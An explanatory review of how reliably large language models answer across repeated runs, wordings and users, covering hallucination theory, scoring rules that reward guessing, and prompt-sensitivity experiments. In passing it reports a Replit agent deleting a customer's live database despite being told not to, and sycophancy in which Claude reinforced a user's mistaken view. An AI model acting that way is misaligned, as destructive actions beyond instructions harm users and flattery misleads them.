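# How reliably large language models answer across prompts and users, and whether more training helps

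## What counts as a reliable answer, and how answers fail

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The input, called the prompt, includes any instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far and the user's question. Developers usually report a model's accuracy, which is the share of test questions it gets right. Reliability is how consistently a system gives good answers when it should. A model with high accuracy can still give one person the right answer and the next person a wrong answer to the same question.

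For example, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, since the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a February 2026 social media post by someone who had tried it on four chat assistants, all of which recommended walking.

A model can give different answers to the same question. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model ten times, in identical words, whether to walk or drive to a car wash. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly chose "drive" seven times, explaining that the car had to be at the car wash, and chose "walk" three times, citing fuel efficiency. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Five models were right every time and 33 never were. The test was designed by a company, and ten runs per model is a small sample (a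 model with a true success rate of 75% would still score ten out of ten about once in 18 tries), but the mixed results are enough to show that a single run is weak evidence of how reliably a model answers.

Rewording a question also affects the answer. In Wunderlich's test, gpt-oss-120b picked "drive" in one of ten runs. Li and colleagues worded the question in six other ways, and the model favoured "drive" in all six. But they also changed the distance to the car wash to 100 metres and measured the model's preference directly instead of having it write an answer, so wording alone may not explain the whole difference.

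Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with no other text, and the model was never right. When Jo added a profile of the user, a woman named Sarah with a Honda Civic parked in her driveway, it was right six times out of 20. The profile gives a hint by mentioning where the car is, so the test changed more than who was asking.

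Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer, of whom 71.5% chose "drive", and concluded that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average human. That comparison mixes up the two properties. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the accuracy of a crowd. Most of those people would probably give the same answer if asked again the next day, though nobody checked. GPT-5 is a single system that answered correctly in seven out of ten runs, so its answer changes from one run to the next.

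Even a right answer can be weak evidence that a model is reliable. Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" on its first run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In ten further runs it gave the same reasoning but answered "walk" every time. Li and colleagues note that a model might also answer "drive" merely because driving is the cautious choice. To check for this, they ask a second question in which the hidden condition no longer applies, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. On 100 such pairs of everyday dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect where the condition applied, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where the condition was gone. Human raters did so about 10% of the time.

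### How a model arrives at an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in each of billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the connections inside the network whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may well follow a question with more questions.

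Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, a scoring system is trained on those judgements, and the model is then trained to give answers that score highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgements with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

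Each training stage rewards something close to, but not the same as, a good answer. Pretraining rewards likely text, fine-tuning rewards resemblance to the examples, and RLHF rewards approval. An automatic check that counts only correct results gives both "I don't know" and a wrong answer a score of zero, which is one reason models guess.

Most of the variation between identical runs arises while the trained model is generating its answer. A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. So "walk" and "drive" each have a probability before either appears on the screen.

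Li and colleagues measured those probabilities in seven models that anyone can download. The distance to the car wash does not affect the right answer, but in all seven models the preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, following much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount but never overrode the effect of distance. Six of the seven models switched to "drive" only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

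Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the software draws that token with probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the answer hangs on one word, and at T = 1 "drive" has 70% and "walk" has 30%. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 84% to 16%, and at T = 2 it becomes 60% to 40%. As T approaches zero the leading word wins every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model repeat itself, which is only useful if the leading answer is right. Where "walk" leads, a temperature near zero produces "walk" on every run. (Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can leave some variation even then.)

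An early draw can also determine the rest of the answer, because each new token depends on the text so far. In another of Jo's conditions, at a temperature of 0.7, the instructions required Claude to write the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Claude now got the car wash question right in 17 of 20 runs. In all 17, it described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there, and then recommended walking.

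### The main failure modes

A reader who knows the facts can spot some failures in a single answer. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Sycophancy is a shift in the answer towards what the user seems to believe or want to hear. One American user interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) complained that Claude had reinforced the user's mistaken view of their own family when it should have been more critical. A model misses an instruction when it fails to do something the prompt plainly asked for, or does something the prompt ruled out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite being told not to. That assistant was an agent, a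 model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. An agent's mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its output.

Other failures show up only when someone compares answers. The simplest is variation on an identical prompt, as with GPT-5, which said to walk to the car wash in three of its answers. Another is prompt sensitivity, where a model's answers change when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

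Text around the question can have a similar effect, though it may change the prompt's content as well as its wording. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the four-part framework from Jo's experiment on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the framework as the only instruction, the model was right in all 20 runs. When the framework was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model was right in none of the runs with one prompt and six with the other.

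Answer quality can also differ between groups of users. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), models gave worse factual answers to users whose profile suggested a basic reading level than to users who seemed advanced. Some of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave the first group incorrect answers or steered them to simpler material. Performance also tends to drop in languages that are rare in the training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A single user is unlikely to notice any of these differences, because they don't see the answers other users would get.

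The last two failure modes depend on the task. Models fail easy items while succeeding on hard ones, which the Safety Report calls "jagged" ability. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet general-purpose models could still fail at counting objects, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's coverage of the report.

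The car wash question is an example of this kind of error, which recent models still make. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests with an impossible premise hidden among numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept the questions that a strong model had already got wrong.

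Answers can also get worse over a long conversation or task. In its September 2026 announcement of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described how this happened in its programming tool Codex. When a session became too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaced the earlier work with a summary, and each summary could drop a detail such as why a fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text.

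These categories overlap, and one kind of fault can hide another. The 33 models that never said "drive" in Wunderlich's test were perfectly consistent, so they would have scored full marks on a test of consistency alone. Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", is right when a model would otherwise make something up, but unhelpful when it could have answered correctly.

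### Measuring success over repeated attempts

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe what happens when a model tries the same task several times. The first, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If a model solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k = p^k.

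For a whole test, one works these out for each task and takes the average.

Imagine two models that both have an accuracy of 80%. Model A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Model B solves every task with probability 0.8. Over eight attempts at each task they look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (one attempt) | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 (at least one success) | 80% | over 99.99% |
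| pass^8 (eight successes) | 80% | about 17% |

For B, pass^8 is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times, or 0.168. At 80% accuracy, a model's pass^8 can only range from B's 17% to A's 80%. Real models fall in between, solving some tasks always, some never and some occasionally, and you can't tell from accuracy alone where in that range a model falls.

The right measure depends on how the answers are used. A programmer with good automatic tests can let a model try eight times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@8 is the right measure for that programmer, and B is the better model. A company whose chatbot answers the same question about refunds for eight customers needs all eight answers to be right, and with B that happens about one time in six. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. A job with eight steps, each with an 80% chance of going right and no chance of repair, succeeds 17%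 of the time.

A is not necessarily more reliable than B or the better choice, because B's errors are random and partly cancel out when its answers are combined. On a question with two possible answers, asking B nine times and taking the majority answer would give the right answer about 98% of the time. Voting doesn't help A, which fails the same fifth of tasks every time, but a user can learn which tasks those are and send them elsewhere. Voting makes results worse when a model is wrong more often than right. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the car wash question correctly four times out of ten, so adding more votes would make the wrong answer, "walk", more likely to win.

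Calibration matters to a user who gets just one answer and wants to know how far to trust it. It is one of twelve metrics into which Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability, and it measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, that group is off by 20 percentage points. The average gap across groups, weighted by group size, is the model's overall calibration error.

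Good calibration does not guarantee useful warnings. Model B could attach "80% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its user would not know which answers to check. Model A could in principle claim certainty on the tasks it solves and abstain on the others, so its user would not need to check any answers.

### What users report

A large part of the burden of unreliable answers is having to check them. Users could easily tolerate an error rate of one in five if they knew which answers were wrong. Because they don't, a careful user has to verify all five, which may take as long as the model saved. One participant in Anthropic's study called this a permanent "fact-check tax".

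For the study, a version of Claude set up as an interviewer spent one week in December 2025 asking 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Claude then sorted their answers into categories. Unreliability was the most cited concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Sycophancy, which had its own category, came up in 10.8% of interviews. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so the ranking shows which concerns came up most often, not which worried people most. Worry about jobs correlated more closely with overall attitudes to AI than any other concern did.

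Anthropic was also studying its own customers, who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and it used its own model to ask the questions and sort the replies. The participants don't represent the general public, but they do have direct experience with AI. In a second pass over the interviews, Anthropic looked for any substantial mention of AI helping or harming decisions. About 37% of participants described unreliability getting in the way of good decisions, while 22% described AI improving them. About four in five of those who raised the harm had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it first-hand, and lawyers also reported the highest rates of actual benefit to their decisions.

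## Theory: why training produces confident errors and uneven answers

Users have to check a model's answers because a wrong one usually looks just like a right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to both stages of training. Pretraining produces a model that makes some false statements even if all its training text is true. The tests developers use to judge later versions then reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added new experiments.

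### Errors that begin in pretraining

A base model could avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, or by reproducing true documents from its training data. But pretraining rewards matching human text in general, which neither strategy does. So how often will a model that matches human text well also write something false?

To find out, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task: sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it gives every statement a probability. Let E be the number of plausible errors. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as "invalid" otherwise. The authors prove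 that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of calibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements from above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

The factor of two arises in both ways of failing the sorting test. The first is that a false statement lands above the threshold. Each such statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. The second is that true statements land below the threshold. If these make up 30% of real text, they are 15% of the test, and a calibrated model must also put 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold have such small probabilities that together they account for at most V/E of the model's total probability,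 so the rest of the 30% goes to false statements.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and we ignore abstention, a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.7% when the model writes an answer. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

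A model that always outputs "I don't know" can avoid the lower bound by having a large δ. If the training text contains the date 60% of the time and "I don't know" otherwise, this model differs from the text by 60 percentage points, and subtracting that difference eliminates the bound. Pretraining tends to reduce such a large δ. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to find improvements that simple. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 fit this explanation, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

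For arbitrary facts, the sorting error depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. If 20% of the text's statements about birthdays concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once are used to estimate how many the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. This doesn't mean that models forget whatever they have seen only once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find plenty more.

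In full, for N training examples, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of examples whose fact appears once and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term matters unless N is very large. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and 100 million guarantee about 18%.

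The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way and is drawn at random, independently of all the others. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions have the same mix of topics as that text. Many real facts are less random. Someone's nationality is a good clue to their first language, for example, so a model can often infer facts missing from its training text. But real training text contains mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates.

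The bound sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. But book and article references also tend to appear in several places, and models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor fit between the model and the task, since a neural network stores titles less dependably than a database does.

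An extreme case of poor fit is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. It could not choose between "her mind" and "his mind" at the end of "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" was too far back. On an even mix of "she" and "he" sentences, any such model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. Counting letters causes similar trouble for modern models, which process tokens instead of letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. More text helps with gaps in knowledge, but correcting this error required working through the word step by step.

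### Why scoring rewards guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain where it would otherwise make something up. Whether that improves its test results depends on the scoring.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A model that has probability p of being right can expect to score

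p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. That is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain when it falls short. At t = 0 there is no penalty and the expected score is simply p. Any guess with some chance of being right then beats abstaining, even a random birthday, which is right once in 365 tries.

The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores zero.

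| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Most tests use the first row. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

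OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below show the results of applying the penalties to the paper's figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
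| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it was wrong nearly three times as often. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. GPT-5-thinking-mini was still far from cautious, since fewer than half of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

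Kalai and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt includes the scoring rule. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 16.0% on SimpleQA and o4-mini had 20.6%. When told to make their best guess because only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 than before, but got only roughly six more right. Most of its earlier abstentions had therefore been good decisions, even though they had made it look less knowledgeable than o4-mini.

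The same researchers then tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. A developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores.

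Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's average score under that rule from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they were still answering too often even when the prompt stated the penalty.

These experiments are good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but weaker evidence that such scores caused today's models to guess, because nobody trained otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The SimpleQA comparison is slight evidence against that causal claim. OpenAI produced a model that abstained on half the questions while the main leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining, so a developer who wants more abstention doesn't have to wait for the leaderboards to change.

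### What happens inside a model that should abstain

If models guess because training rewarded guessing, they should sometimes answer a question despite having information that they can't answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such cases inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a text that lacked the necessary information.

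For the first token of each reply, the researchers took the highest raw score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest raw score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". When the result was positive, they predicted that the model would answer. These predictions matched what the models wrote in 97.6% of cases.

When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the result was lower for the unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, so the models had information about what they could not answer. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the result still favoured answering.

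To find the components responsible, the team attached an adjustable dial to each component in a model's layers. They tuned the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing every dial towards "on" in one run and towards "off" in another. If a component made no difference, its dial moved with the push, so the components that mattered were those whose dials resisted it. These made up about 5% of components in a typical model. Those that favoured answering tended to sit in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the lead that answering had by then. Amplifying the components that favoured answering tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying those that favoured abstaining a thousandfold still left many mistaken answers.

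A small classifier that read only these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own first-token scores at deciding whether to answer. It also reduced mistaken abstentions from 32% to 13%. The components therefore contained useful information that the models did not fully use in their own decisions.

This partly fits the guessing account, since many of the bad answers came from models that carried signs of not having a good one. The 32% fits it less well. A model perfectly adapted to tests that don't penalize wrong answers would never abstain, but these models declined almost a third of the questions they should have answered. Their training had taught them to abstain, but they often did so on the wrong questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine how the circuit arose, so they cannot say whether scoring rules produced it. They also left out wrong answers to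 questions that have an answer, such as a question about an obscure person's birthday.

### Whether some hallucination is inevitable

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that no amount of scaling can remove hallucination completely. In their first proof, they number all models and all questions from 0. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

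The proof is logically valid, but its "correct" answers have no connection with facts about the world. It defines them so that every model misses one, and it counts any other output, including "I don't know", as a hallucination. It shows that no model can match every possible set of correct answers.

A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model. The printed proof contains a slip. It selects the model for question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model comes up only once. Going through the list in an order that returns to every model infinitely often would fix this, but the objection about abstention would remain.

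Another proof uses a real problem, determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can do this for every program and input. If a language model got only finitely many of these questions wrong, a program could store the right answers to those in a table and use the model for the rest. That program would answer every question correctly, which Turing proved impossible, so the model must get infinitely many wrong.

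But this proof allows only "yes" and "no" as answers. Turing's result rules out a system that answers every question correctly, but a system that can also answer "I don't know" can avoid ever being wrong. For example, it could run each program for an hour and answer "yes" if the program stops in that time and "I don't know" if it doesn't. This would leave infinitely many questions open.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, and that the number of examples needed to learn such facts grows at least in proportion to their number. This is consistent with the birthday argument. Every model will therefore have gaps in its knowledge, but a gap leads to a hallucination only if the model answers anyway.

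Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be of little use for most of what people ask. They also cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that points to a more general trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid text or fails to cover the full range of valid text.

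Abstaining well also requires a model to estimate whether it can answer correctly. OpenAI observes that this can be easy for a weak model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, but one with some ability has to estimate its confidence each time. OpenAI also claims that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. Even if that is right, the four models that scored below zero at the higher penalties had not achieved calibration.

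### Why the same question gets different answers

A model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, which arguments about abstention don't explain. Random sampling explains much of the variation between runs, but answers can differ even at a temperature of zero.

The reason is that computers round numbers as they go, so the order of an addition can affect the total. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds that to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traced the problem to the way servers process several users' requests together. The size of the group depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in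 which the software adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. After the researchers rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, repeated runs gave identical text.

A model's accuracy also depends on how common the relevant text is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that because models are trained to predict text, probability affects their answers even on problems where it should be irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same for every message, but GPT-4 did better when the decoded sentence was likely. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common online, than with rarer shifts. In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning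 model o1 did much better overall, but probability still affected its accuracy.

Those models are now old, but the car wash question looks like a recent example of the same error. Advice to walk short distances is common, which may be why so many models give it even when the user needs to bring the car. If McCoy and colleagues are right, models are especially likely to get an unusual question wrong when it resembles a common one, because the usual answer to the common one is so probable.

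Neither account explains why a model might respond differently to two ordinary wordings with the same meaning. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this by treating the model as a mathematical function. Inside the model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer transforms in turn. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings of a question, and let P be the probability of the right next token. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how a function changes over a short distance from its slope at the starting point, much as a walker can estimate the height a few steps ahead from the steepness underfoot. Here it gives

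log P(h₁) − log P(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀),

where g is the slope, or gradient, in every direction at h₀. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then puts a ceiling on the size of the change:

|log P(h₁) − log P(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Rewording a prompt can change the logarithm of the probability by at most the steepness of the function times the distance between the two hidden states. A drop of 0.69 in the logarithm halves the probability, for example from 60% to 30%. If both wordings produced almost the same hidden state, this limit would be close to zero and the wording would hardly matter.

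Liu and Chu found the opposite. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of five datasets and ran them through 11 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, on one multiple-choice test, the distance between wordings grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope became gentler across the layers, but not by enough to stop the ceiling from rising. In an image classifier studied for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the stages. Some of this contrast may be unavoidable, because the next word in a text depends on the text's style as well as its meaning, so a language model must track both.

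The explanation has gaps. A high ceiling allows a large change in the answer but doesn't make one likely, and a Taylor expansion is accurate only over short distances, so 70 may be too far. Liu and Chu report that their ceiling correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. They also forced the hidden states for two wordings to match at a chosen layer, which consistently made the models less sensitive. This is more direct evidence, although matching the hidden states would probably make the answers more similar whatever had made them differ. The largest of the 11 models had 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the explanation applies to the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

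## Experiments that reword the same question

Liu and Chu's formula gives an upper limit on how far a change of wording could move a model's answer. To measure the actual effect, researchers write several versions of each prompt in a test with known answers, all asking for the same thing, and score the model on every version. Many set the temperature to zero to remove almost all randomness. They often report the spread, which is the accuracy with the best version minus the accuracy with the worst.

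A spread is easy to misread. Trying more versions can widen it but never narrow it, so a spread over 48 layouts will tend to be larger than one over 12. A spread also compares total scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right with each of two wordings, but fails a different ten each time. The spread is zero, but for 20 of the questions, whether the model answers correctly depends on which wording the user chose.

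In the best-known early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar and colleagues varied the formatting of prompts. The largest effect in that study was 76 percentage points, according to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Mizrahi and colleagues found in *State of What Art?* (2024) that the version of the prompt could also change which model performed best. For example, Hua, Tang and colleagues report in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the order of four models on a science test.

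Cao and colleagues looked at individual requests in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that even strong models did much worse on the least favourable wording. Alkaeed (2026) notes in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that it was often impossible to predict which wording would be worst. These three studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are out of date.

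### Changing only the layout

Test designers often put a few solved examples before the question to show the model what an answer should look like, separating them with a comma, a new line or some other mark. Su and colleagues tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as separators, changing nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to mathematics, scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could make any of these models rank first by choosing the separator.

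OpenAI's GPT-4o had an even larger spread of 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". But its average over all the separators was 69.3%, or about 70.6% without the question mark. Much of the spread therefore comes from a single character that few people would use to separate examples. The three smaller models also did poorly with "&" and "#", which people do use.

Telling Qwen2.5 7B which separator the prompt used raised its score by 14.2 points. This suggests that part of the model's difficulty was working out where one example ended and the next began.

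Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied the layout of answer options in questions about images. They tested 48 layouts, combining four kinds of label (such as A or 1), four ways of setting off the label (such as a dot or brackets) and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for the first or last one could not explain the results. On one of their five tests, changing the layout moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-to-last place to first, and its accuracy varied by nearly 50 points.

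Part of the explanation is how each model's software divides text into tokens. It may merge the opening bracket and the letter in "(A)" into one token, so the model has to answer "A" even though the token for a plain "A" never appeared in the prompt. Several models often lost accuracy in layouts where this happened. Gemma 3's software always kept the label separate, and Gemma 3's accuracy varied least.

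Both teams also compared models of different sizes. The table gives the spread in percentage points.

| Test | Smaller model | Spread | Larger model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions, 30 separators | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | Llama 3.1 70B | 40 |
| Image questions, 48 layouts | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 2.7 |
| Image questions, 48 layouts | Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 | Gemma 3 27B | 5.9 |
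| Image questions, 48 layouts | GPT-5.2 nano | 4.2 | GPT-5.2 mini | 4.2 |

The larger model was more accurate in all four pairs, but clearly less sensitive in only one. Layout could outweigh size, since Qwen2.5-VL 7B beat the 32B model in seven of the 48 layouts. The two GPT-5.2 models, the most recent in the table, had a spread of only 4.2 points, compared with 50 for LLaVA-OV, although the two figures come from different tests.

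### Changing the words

Real users also choose different words, which layout experiments don't test. Alkaeed reworded questions from a medical exam, either by replacing terms with synonyms ("dyspnea" for "shortness of breath") or by restructuring the sentences. In one example, the model had to diagnose a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, a wheeze and a barrel-shaped chest, and give the diagnosis and an explanation in two labelled fields. With the original prompt, it correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the right labels. With synonyms, it made the same diagnosis but renamed the fields. With restructured sentences, it wrongly chose pulmonary oedema.

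Alkaeed found that models generally handled new words better than rearranged sentences, and that models trained on medical text were fragile too. We can infer little from this about current assistants, because the models were as old as GPT-3.5. Some replacements also changed the question's meaning, such as replacing "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". A model that changes its answer after such a replacement is not necessarily unreliable.

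Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, worked on a much larger scale. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten new versions of each. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers then calculated the average score of the 11 versions and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The best-fitting line was

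average score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation.

On this line, an instruction with a standard deviation of 5 points has an expected average score of about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 has an expected average of about 72. The line accounts for 70% of the variation in average score between instructions.

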